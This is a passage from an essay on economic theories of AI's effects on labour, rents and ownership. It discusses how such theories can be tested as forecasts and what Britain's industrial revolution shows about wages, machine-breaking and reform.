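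Acemoglu also counted only some of the ways AI could help. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four channels in his framework. His figure covers two of them, automation and the help AI gives people with their remaining tasks, but leaves out new tasks and improvements to machines that already do a task. It also leaves out faster scientific research, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years, and that now looks like a mistake.

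How fast firms adopt AI doesn't depend only on how good the models are. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas points out that experimenters prompt people to use the tools and often train them, while ordinary workers have to figure out for themselves when AI is useful. He cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. The average saving measured in experiments may therefore be too high for the economy as a whole, even if the tools have improved since. The theorem is also less reliable for big changes, because the tasks that people still do can become bottlenecks.

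### Which tasks go matters as much as how many

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, object to forecasting from exposure alone. After 1980, computers took over a lot of the routine work done by both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but outcomes for the two groups moved in opposite directions. The basic task model and the exposure scores would predict similar outcomes for both.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
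|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert tasks, such as checking prices against a standard |
| US jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this with two assumptions. The first is that experts can do novices' tasks but novices can't do experts' tasks. The second is that an occupation's tasks are bundled, so anyone in it must be able to do every task that machines don't. Computers removed the easy part of accounting work and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do what remained, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers removed the hard part and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

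They tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and scoring the expertise of each task by its vocabulary. Rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, indicate specialised work. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain jobs. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment.

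Some of this has other explanations. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting jobs may have shrunk because clients needed only so much accounting. Online shopping surely created warehouse jobs, and weaker unions may have held down pay in them. But these explanations would not predict the pattern across hundreds of occupations.

The forecast for AI depends on which tasks it leaves to people. If AI drafts the contract and the lawyer only checks the names, more people can do the job and pay should fall. If AI checks the names and the lawyer still negotiates, pay should rise but fewer lawyers should be employed. Braverman's deskilling thesis fits the inventory clerks well and the accounting clerks badly. The model predicts little if AI does both the routine and the expert parts of the lawyer's work, because it assumes that a person must still do the remaining tasks.

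Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, drop automation altogether, arguing that people mostly use current AI as a tool. In one of their models, workers need particular expertise to use AI well, and the more workers have that expertise, the larger the productivity gain and the smaller the rise in inequality. In the other, AI changes which tasks workers can do with their ordinary skills, and workers move to the tasks that pay best. Productivity is lower when too few people do an essential task, while inequality depends on how many crowd into a narrow range of tasks. Improvements in AI can therefore raise productivity and inequality together at one stage and move them in opposite directions at another.

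Their remedy is education and training. This follows fairly naturally from a model without capital, where all income goes to workers and the only question is how they divide it. If AI agents increasingly do whole tasks unaided, the model will describe a shrinking part of the economy.

### Automation and rents

The task model represents power through rents, economists' term for the part of a wage above what a worker could earn elsewhere. A rent may come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra to keep staff motivated. Extra pay for danger or scarce skills doesn't count. In the last section's example, a unionised worker earned $30 an hour and could produce only $20 elsewhere, so the rent was $10.

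In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show that firms will target automation at jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, even when the technology is no better suited to those jobs than to others. Suppose similar workers hold jobs paying $20, $24 and $30 an hour, and new software can do any of them for $25. Firms automate only the $30 jobs, and the people who held them end up in the $20 ones. Pay within the group becomes more equal because its best-paid members lose the most, but the group as a whole falls further behind other workers.

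This is inefficient as well as hard on the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States removed people from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. For example, a firm might pay $135 for work by people who could produce $100 in another job. If a machine does the work for 30 percent less, or $94.50, the firm saves $40.50 and the workers lose $35, so the economy gains $5.50. The lost rents cancel 86 percent of the saving. If the machine were only 20 percent cheaper, the firm would still install it, but this would be excessive automation, like the $25 machine in the last section. For 1980 to 2016, they estimate that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

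Acemoglu told MIT News, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity" (Dizikes 2026, *Study*). For example, a company may be happy with a call-centre system that handles calls worse than the staff it replaces, if those staff are expensive enough.

Marx called machinery a weapon against strikes, and both his theory and Acemoglu and Restrepo's rents model predict that machines will arrive first where workers have won the most. In the rents model, employers don't need to want to defeat workers. A manager who has never heard of the union will make the same choice by comparing the cost of labor with the cost of machines. If two workplaces cost the same to run and one is full of militant workers, Marx expects machines there first, while the rents model predicts no difference between the two.

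In Marx's account, displaced workers join the reserve army of the unemployed and lower wages generally. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead assume that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so their model can't produce a permanent pool of unemployed people. In their model, displaced workers compete with others for the remaining tasks, which spreads some of the wage loss to other groups, but the lost rents fall entirely on the group that had them.

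Marx accounts for threats better than Acemoglu and Restrepo do. They hold rents fixed, so a firm must either pay the $30 wage or install the machine. A union that knew about the $25 machine might accept $25 and keep the jobs, and its members would still earn more than the $20 on offer elsewhere. The threat of the machine would then move $5 an hour from workers to owners without anyone buying it. Researchers who count installed machines would miss this transfer, and it may matter more with AI, since an employer can subscribe to an AI service much faster than it can install a production line.

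Medical licensing raises doctors' pay, and this rent makes their work an attractive target for automation, but the same rules may forbid software to sign a prescription. The model implies that AI will reach the best-protected jobs first only if the rules that raise pay in those jobs don't also reserve the tasks for people.

### Who owns the machines, and where do new tasks come from?

In the task arithmetic, workers' income per head fell from 60 to 56.7 while owners' income rose from 40 to 48.3. If every worker held an equal stake in the machines, each would be 5 better off, whereas most people would be poorer if a few families owned all the machines. The model gives the same labour share in both cases.

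Acemoglu and Restrepo's rents model assumes that firms make machines at a constant cost and use them up at once, and that competition removes any profit. Owners therefore gain nothing, and all income left after paying for machines goes to workers. These assumptions simplify the mathematics and isolate the effect on wages, but they poorly describe a market in which a few companies own the leading AI models and can charge more than the models cost to run.

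The other gap is that the models don't explain where new tasks come from, though the case for reinstatement depends on them. Assuming four new tasks instead of none changes the forecast from a 5.5 percent pay cut to a small raise. In the MIT article on the economics of AI, Acemoglu asks where new tasks for people will come from with generative AI, and answers, "I don't think we know those yet." Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want developers to aim for technology that makes human skills more valuable, but that is a goal rather than a prediction.

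Autor and three colleagues found that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise, according to the MIT Stone Center's research summary *What makes new work different from more work?*. Public policy can create such work. The factories that the United States built during the Second World War seem to have moved local people into better-paid, more skilled jobs. An institutional economist would ask who had the power to get the factories built.

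New tasks help wages only while people are better at them than machines, an advantage Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed in 2018. Adapting earlier machines to a new job took years of engineering. If an AI model can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, firms may automate it before anyone earns higher wages for doing it.

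## How can theories this broad be scored as forecasts?

A forecaster has to guess more than the number of new tasks. Growth models need a value for how easily machines replace people, and institutional theories need an assumption about whether unions and competition law will remain effective. Anyone who makes these guesses after seeing the outcome can make almost any of the theories fit, so a fair comparison needs rules that everyone accepts beforehand.

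### Explanations, forecasts and conditions

Suppose labour's share of income falls over the next ten years. Afterwards, a growth economist can attribute the fall to AI being a good substitute for workers, a Marxist to a rise in unpaid labour, an institutional economist to weak unions, and a task modeller to a shortage of new tasks. These explanations may all be sensible, but none would have helped a finance ministry plan for the fall.

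Tests on past episodes have a similar problem, because a theory deserves only a little credit for fitting evidence its author already had. It deserves much more for fitting evidence that came later. Britain's first industrial revolution was over before anyone had written down any of the four theories in its present form, and Marx drew much of his evidence from British factories. Economists liked the Cobb-Douglas formula because it reproduced a steady labour share they already knew about.

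An unconditional forecast states what will happen, for example that labour's share of American income will be below 55 percent in 2036. A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else is true, for example that the share will be below 55 percent in 2036 if unions still cover less than a tenth of private-sector workers. The economist John Cochrane drew this distinction in reply to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, an essay on why experts forecast so badly. He argued that economists are poor at unconditional forecasts but fairly good at conditional ones, such as predicting the effect of a tax or a tariff, which is what most of them study.

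The economist Robin Hanson replied that conditional forecasts can be scored too, by counting only those whose conditions come true. Many forecasts then drop out, so it takes more of them to tell skill from luck. Gardner and Tetlock raised a harder problem. Governments rarely do exactly what a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who gets the outcome wrong can insist that the condition was never really met. For institutional theories, the remedy is to define the condition with a number, such as union coverage, and to record it before looking at wages.

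A planner can also learn very little from a confident conditional forecast. Suppose an economist gives a 70 percent chance that labour's share will fall if unions stay weak, and 20 percent if they recover. If the chance that unions stay weak is 60 percent, the overall chance of a fall is 50 percent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2). Gardner and Tetlock found virtually no evidence that experts are better at predicting changes of policy or regime than at predicting their effects.

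### Direction, timing, size and mechanism

"AI will lower the labour share" gives only a direction, and a coin toss would get that right about half the time. Without a date, the forecast can't fail, because the forecaster can always say it needs a few more years. The forecasts of a financial "liquidation" that named no year had this problem. Predicting the size of the change makes a forecast much more likely to be wrong, so a forecaster who does so should get more credit for coming close.

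A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reason. Market power can cut labour's share as much as automation can, so someone who predicted that automation would cause a fall might get the direction, the date and perhaps even the size right when the real cause was higher prices. To check the mechanism, a researcher has to look for something only one cause would produce, such as a larger fall in the industries that automated most.

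### Beating the trend

The simplest baseline for any theory is a forecast that the recent trend will continue. This baseline requires no economic theory, so a theory that can't beat it adds nothing useful to a forecast.

Suppose labour's share fell from 64 to 62 percent over the last ten years. The trend forecast for ten years from now is 60 percent. A theorist who expects AI to speed up the fall predicts 56 percent.

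| Labour share after ten years | Trend forecast (60%) misses by | Theorist (56%) misses by | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 3 points | 1 point | Theorist |
| 59% | 1 point | 3 points | Trend |
| 63% | 3 points | 7 points | Trend |

In the middle row, the share fell by three points. The trend forecast predicted a fall of two points and the theorist predicted six, so the theory made the forecast worse, even though the theorist may want to count the fall as a success. The theorist's forecast is more accurate than the trend forecast only if the share ends up below 58 percent.

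Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* covers a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

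If a theorist gives an 80 percent chance that the share will fall, and it does, the score is 0.08 (0.2² + 0.2²). If it doesn't fall, the score is 1.28. Suppose the share fell in seven of the last ten periods, so the naive forecast is 70 percent. That forecast scores 0.18 if the share falls and 0.98 if it doesn't. The theorist's score is 0.10 better than the naive forecast's when the share falls and 0.30 worse when it doesn't, so the theorist does better on average only if the share falls more than three-quarters of the time. One period is very little evidence of how often the share falls, and there have not been many periods with AI so far.

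### Can there be laws of history?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting the course of history as a whole is impossible in principle, because the growth of knowledge affects history and nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow. He also warned against confusing a trend with a law. A trend such as population growth may continue for centuries and then reverse within a decade, because it depends on conditions that can change.

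Popper's argument applies fairly strongly to AI, because AI is itself a growth of knowledge. No one could have predicted from *Capital* that machines would learn to write essays before they learned to clean a kitchen. But the argument does not rule out conditional forecasts. In a passage quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history*, Popper accepted that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen "under certain conditions". Marx's claim that employers will use whatever machines they get to weaken strikes is a forecast of this kind.

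Mises Wire notes that some defenders of Marx reply that he never made unconditional predictions. That is a fair reading of his claim that the rate of profit tends to fall, which he qualified with a list of opposing forces. But the claim helps a forecaster only if someone can estimate how strong those forces are, and Marx did not.

Popper accepted that Marx's early predictions were testable, but he thought events had refuted them and that Marxists had then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He called this a "conventionalist twist" in a passage that Oddly Influenced (2026) reprints.

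The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict, because good scientists often keep a theory that the facts seem to contradict. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept his theory of gravity and looked for another planet that might be pulling it off course. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to successful predictions of new facts, and degenerating if they only explain away old failures. His favourite example of success was Edmond Halley's prediction, decades ahead, of a comet's return.

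Lakatos asked whether Marxism had ever successfully predicted a "stunning novel fact" and answered "Never!" Marxism had predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. Marxists explained each failure afterwards, for example by attributing the rise in workers' living standards to imperialism.

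Lakatos's list is damaging but selective. Marx contradicted himself on absolute impoverishment, and Lakatos left out the predictions about relative impoverishment and the growth of large firms, on which Marx was more consistent. The economist Mark Blaug applied Lakatos's test in *A Methodological Appraisal of Marxian Economics* (1980) and also judged the programme to be degenerating. He accepted that Marx had made real predictions, but thought that later Marxists had mostly patched the theory or argued over its internal consistency. He also complained that mainstream economists rarely exposed their own theories to refutation.

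In a 1990 article, published in Portuguese as *Marxismo como Ciência* (2025), the sociologist Michael Burawoy defended Marxism by Lakatos's own test. He objected that Lakatos had condemned a whole tradition without studying its history, and proposed judging its branches separately. His best case is Leon Trotsky's 1906 argument that Russia's middle class was too weak to overthrow the tsar, so workers would have to do it and would then push on to socialism. Trotsky also predicted that the revolution would turn against itself if none followed in the West. He published this account eleven years before the 1917 revolution, although Lakatos had dismissed the Marxist explanation of why revolution came first to backward Russia as an excuse invented afterward.

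Burawoy also credits Rosa Luxemburg, who warned in 1918 that without a free press and elected assemblies, the Bolshevik government would become a dictatorship of officials. He is much more critical of Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist who answered every disappointment by arguing that capitalism still had room to grow and that revolution would come later.

Trotsky's forecast counts against Lakatos's "Never!" It is weaker evidence that Marxists forecast well in general, because Burawoy chose it decades later from a huge literature in which some predictions were bound to come true. Trotsky was also wrong about the West, where he expected workers to follow Russia's example. The successful forecasts concern revolutions and governments, so they are little evidence of how well Marxists can predict changes in wages or ownership when machines improve.

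Burawoy also mentions critics' complaint that the test allows a verdict only in hindsight, because a degenerating programme may always recover. *The Neo-Marxist Legacy in American Sociology* (Manza and McCarthy, 2011) discusses Burawoy's approach alongside that of the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who wanted Marxist and non-Marxist theories to compete over which better explains the same events. Wright's approach is easier to use for AI because it requires only that the rival theories make predictions about the same things.

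### How experts with one big theory have done

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of expert forecasting before the tournaments. He collected forecasts over 20 years from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists and journalists. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) counts 82,361 probability estimates, while Gardner and Tetlock count some 28,000 predictions. The two figures are consistent because most questions had three possible answers. A question about economic growth might offer faster, slower and about the same, and the experts estimated the probability of each, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

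In Tetlock's study, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Political ideology and qualifications made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves "foxes". The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, while the hedgehogs lost to both.

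Hedgehogs predicted too much change and learned little from their mistakes, and both habits matter for a contest between grand theories. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, required. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs moved 80 percent of the required distance when their forecasts succeeded but 19 percent when they failed. Foxes whose forecasts had failed moved 59 percent. If a failed forecast called for cutting a confidence of 90 percent to 60, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 84 and a typical fox at about 72. Hedgehogs' excuses for failure included bad luck, a near miss, and being right but too early.

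Hedgehogs make bolder forecasts, and Gardner and Tetlock accept that when a big surprise comes, some hedgehogs can usually claim to have foreseen it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms. LeCompte reports that Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable bonus brought hedgehogs' scores up to those of foxes.

Tetlock scored people, though, not theories. A free-market economist who explains everything by supply and demand is as much a hedgehog as a Marxist who explains everything by class. His results are a reason to distrust anyone who forecasts AI's effects from only one of the four families, including growth theory. They are weaker evidence about which family is best. A forecaster who drew on all four might do better than one who relied on any single family.

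### The predictions side by side

The table shows the direction each family predicts as AI improves and the main condition for that prediction. Many predictions are blank because growth and task-based models leave out much of what the other two families cover.

| | Growth models | Marxian theory | Institutional theory | Task-based models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Steady; falls if machines replace workers easily | Falls, unless pay keeps up with productivity | Falls where workers are poorly organised | Falls if automation outpaces new tasks |
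| Wages of displaced workers (**all agree**) | Fall for a skill that machines master | Fall as the reserve army grows | Fall, but less where unions are strong | Fall, most for workers paid above their next-best job |
| Concentration of ownership (**none disagrees**) | Rises if capital's share rises and the rich save more | Rises through competition, mergers and credit | Rises unless law and politics prevent it | No prediction |
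| Control over work | No prediction | Shifts to managers, who simplify jobs | Shifts to managers unless unions or law give workers a say | None on control; skill falls if machines take the expert tasks |
| Profit rate | Steady in the long run; stays high if robots can build robots | Falls, unless cheaper machines or low pay offset it | Rises where owners face little competition | Steady by assumption |
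| Political reaction | No prediction | Workers organise and eventually revolt; no date | Owners entrench themselves unless organised opponents win reforms | No prediction |
| Divergence between countries | Small where saving and technology are similar | Disputed: Cohen expects similar ownership eventually, Brenner does not | Large, following existing laws and unions | Grows at first, as high-wage countries automate sooner |

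A fall in the wages of people whose jobs AI takes over would support all four families equally, so it wouldn't help us choose between them. Rising concentration of ownership would help little more, because no family predicts the opposite. The size and cause of the increase could still be informative. If ownership became just as concentrated in countries with strict competition laws and high wealth taxes as in countries without them, that would favour Marx over the institutional economists.

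A fall in the labour share is a weak test because every family of theories is consistent with it. It is more useful to look at where the share falls most. Task-based models predict the largest falls in the industries that automate fastest, while institutional theory predicts them in the countries with the weakest unions. The profit rate separates the families more sharply, since Marx expected a long decline and growth economists expect no trend, but it is hard to measure for companies whose chips lose value at an uncertain speed.

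Scoring also needs a rule for questions a theory doesn't address. A theory that makes no prediction about politics can't get politics wrong, so counting mistakes would favor the theories that predict the least. The fairest rule is to use the trend forecast wherever a theory makes no prediction. Growth models then score well on politics if the trend continues, and Marxian and institutional theorists gain only if they correctly predict a change that the trend forecast would miss.

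## Which theory fits Britain's first industrial age?

Britain from about 1770 to 1870 is the longest record of how new machines affected wages, profits and political power, and every family of theories has tried to explain it. Marxian theory partly grew out of this period, so the period isn't a neutral test. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, arrived in Manchester in 1842 and published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. Sherwood (1985), in *Engels, Marx, Malthus, and the Machine*, argues that Marx derived the idea of the reserve army from this book.

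Engels had come during a severe slump. In the manufacturing districts in 1842 and 1843, 36 percent of workers over age twelve had no job, 43 percent worked part-time and only 21 percent worked full-time. He took the slump as a model of what would eventually happen to workers everywhere.

### Did workers fall behind?

Engels believed that factory owners were growing rich while wages stood still. The economic historian Robert Allen later named the period "Engels' pause". According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. The profit share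 rose from about 20 to more than 40 percent.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He first corrects the best-known comparison of output and wage growth. Using the output estimates Allen relied on and Allen's own cost-of-living index, he finds that output per worker rose 39 percent and wages rose 18 percent.

His more important objection is to the prices Allen used. Calculating labour's share means dividing pay by the price of what the economy produces. Allen had no good index of that price, so he used the cost of living, which mostly reflects food, clothing and rent. But Britain was producing huge amounts of cotton cloth that got cheaper every year, and much of it went abroad. The table shows the results of both methods using Crafts's figures, with 1770 as 100 for the first three rows.

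| | 1800 | 1840 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 143.9 | +26% |
| Pay ÷ cost of living | 109.3 | 127.1 | +16% |
| Pay ÷ price of output | 104.2 | 139.8 | +34% |
| Labour share, using the cost of living | 55.8% | 51.3% | −4.5 points |
| Labour share, using the price of output | 55.8% | 59.2% | +3.4 points |

A worker's wage came to buy only a little more bread, but the mill owner had to sell much more cloth to pay it. Some of the gain from cheaper cloth went to foreign customers rather than to workers or mill owners. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of imports.

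Crafts puts the labour share at 55.8 percent in 1800 and 60.2 percent in 1860, although the wages in his table imply about 62 percent for 1860. Capital's share rose from 17.2 percent in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but land's share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. On these figures, industrialists gained at the expense of landowners, and workers' share barely moved.

Allen had already partly answered this in 2009. He divided total wages in pounds by national income in pounds, which requires no price index, and found that this share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But he took national income from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose growth estimates Crafts thinks were much too high. In a 2019 study that Crafts cites, Allen instead used contemporaries' estimates of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, and found a labour share of 56.6 percent in both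 1798 and 1846. Crafts seems to have the better case on income shares.

Allen is still right that workers' living standards lagged. Even on Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose only 27 percent. Other wage series make the lag smaller. Crafts reports that Gregory Clark found a 46.5 percent rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840, and that Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found 35 percent. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2018) uses the pay of workers on annual contracts, because historians don't know how many days a year day-labourers worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series. Allen objects that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and adds that even Clark's index shows a pause.

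Another reason wages rose slowly is that there wasn't much growth to share. Crafts calculates that steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt's patent.

### Allen's model of the pause

Allen explained the pause by changing the Solow growth model so that savings depend on who receives the income. In his model, workers save nothing, which is roughly what surviving household budgets show, while capitalists save about 20 percent of their income and landowners about 14 percent. Machines are also very poor substitutes for workers in his model. He put the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2 in 1810, partly because each new urban worker needed a fairly fixed amount of housing and infrastructure.

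After 1800, new technology raised the productivity of labour quickly, which in the model has the same effect as adding workers. Capital didn't keep up, so it became scarce and its return rose. With an elasticity of 0.2, the exponent in the formula for income shares given earlier is −4, so a 10 percent fall in capital per unit of effective labour raises the ratio of profits to wages by about half. Allen used a more flexible formula, but the logic is the same. Owners then saved part of their extra profits, and investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century capital had caught up with technology, and after that wages rose with output.

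Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed. Without the faster technical progress, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. Without population growth, the pause disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip so many additional workers. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. But the population grew about as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

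The simulation's timing is impressive because Allen used no data on income shares between 1770 and 1860 to set it up. But he fixed the labour share at 68 percent for 1770 and 58 percent for 1860, so the size of the fall was an input. If Crafts is right that the share hardly fell, part of what the model explains did not happen.

Allen's result also means that the pattern Engels saw doesn't confirm Marx's explanation of it. In Marx's theory, wages stagnate because machines keep refilling the reserve army of labour. In Allen's model, everyone has a job, and wages stagnate because owners have not yet built enough machines, houses and railways. More investment in machinery therefore worsens the stagnation in Marx's theory but ends it in Allen's model.

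Allen later moved closer to Marx. In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (Allen, 2016), he argues that machines destroyed one hand trade after another and that displaced workers held down pay elsewhere. In his account, wages in general could rise only after most hand trades had gone, around the middle of the century. The two mechanisms could have worked together, but we can't tell from the average wage how much each contributed.

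### The handloom weavers

The mechanism is easier to see in the cotton industry. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795. Women who spun at home lost most of their earnings. Allen estimates that their pay fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence by 1795, although Humphries and Schneider dispute the 12-pence peak. Yarn became cheap but still had to be woven by hand at home, so weavers' pay soared.

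Handloom weavers' wages then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. The number of handloom weavers still rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, but had fallen to 43,000 by 1850.

Task-based models explain well why mechanising spinning and mechanising weaving had different effects. Mechanised spinning created demand for weaving, which people still did by hand. When the power loom arrived, machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers.

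The power loom can't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Pay per piece of cloth was already falling soon after 1800, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and Lancashire offered few other jobs, so people kept entering the trade even as it paid less and less. This looks more like the crowding that Marx described than like displacement by a machine. The power loom did its worst damage later, as the number in use rose to more than 100,000 by 1833.

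By 1820 a weaver could have earned more in a factory, if a job was available. Acemoglu and Johnson use the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) to explain why many were unwilling to go. Weavers at home decided when to work and sold cloth rather than labour, while factory workers had long, fixed hours under close supervision. Factory owners also commonly agreed not to hire people who had quit a rival in the same area, and they replaced skilled men with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Brown (1990), in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, found that part of a power-loom weaver's pay compensated for high rents and bad sanitation. Control over work clearly shifted to owners in these decades, regardless of what happened to the labour share.

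### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had been wrong. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, since he had entered Parliament in 1819 and served on its committee on poor relief.

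Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagines a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he spends his usual £2,000 on himself, £5,500 is left for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit £2,000, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

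The economist Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower general wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's example, in which people who would have produced goods for workers build the machine instead. The other was a machine that used up more goods for workers than it produced. Ricardo had discussed a similar case, in which a farmer replaces men with horses and feeds the horses what the men used to eat.

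Senior's reply is fair but limited. Ricardo's conclusion fits what happened to the weavers, but his example requires total output to fall, and British cotton output was rising fast. Ricardo also thought that machines usually spread gradually, and that cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually hire more workers. That is close to Allen's account of how the pause ended.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

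From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, smashed knitting frames and other equipment, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers followed in 1830 with the Captain Swing riots, named after the imaginary leader whose name they signed on threatening letters. The Swing unrest lasted until 1832 and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking in 45 counties.

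The rioters' main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located the machines by searching farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known threshing machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

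This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with a lot of clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how discontented their labourers were. This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 more riots for each additional machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to machines missing from their records. The result is good evidence that threshing machines caused unrest, but the exact number is hard to trust.

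The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had grazed animals. These findings fit Marx's view that people with nothing to live on except wages suffer most from machinery. They fit his political forecast less well, because he expected revolt from industrial workers brought together in factories, and these rioters were farm labourers with few factories nearby.

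The state crushed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that connects the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. That supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share political power when they fear revolution. An earlier draft of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The main text of the published article leaves this finding out, so it deserves less weight.

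### Did reform raise wages?

Acemoglu and Johnson give an institutional explanation for why the pause in wage growth ended. Before 1832, fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. From about 1850, railways and heavy industry created many new tasks for workers, while unions and a wider franchise helped workers claim a share of the gains. The main reforms were spread over six decades.

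| Reform | Year | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Combination Acts | 1824 | Unions became legal, but strikers still risked prosecution |
| First Reform Act | 1832 | More middle-class men could vote |
| Factory Act | 1833 | Limited children's hours in textile mills and created inspectors |
| Ten Hours Act | 1847 | Limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills |
| Second Reform Act | 1867 | Many urban working men could vote |
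| Trade Union Act | 1871 | Gave unions and their funds legal protection |
| Third Reform Act | 1884 | Many rural working men could vote |

Allen dates the rise in wages to about 1840, a generation before most working men could vote or unions had secure legal protection, so neither change can have started it. Allen's account, in which capital catches up with technology, fits the timing better. The early factory acts mattered mainly for hours and child labour, which a wage series doesn't capture.

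The institutional account is stronger for the later decades. Between 1860 and 1900, Allen's measure of the real wage grew by 1.61 percent a year and output per worker by 1.03 percent, and his model, which has no unions, follows income shares less accurately in this period. But cheap American grain lowered the cost of food after 1870, so real wages could grow faster than output per worker without any change in bargaining power. Allen thinks the grain mattered less than productivity and investment.

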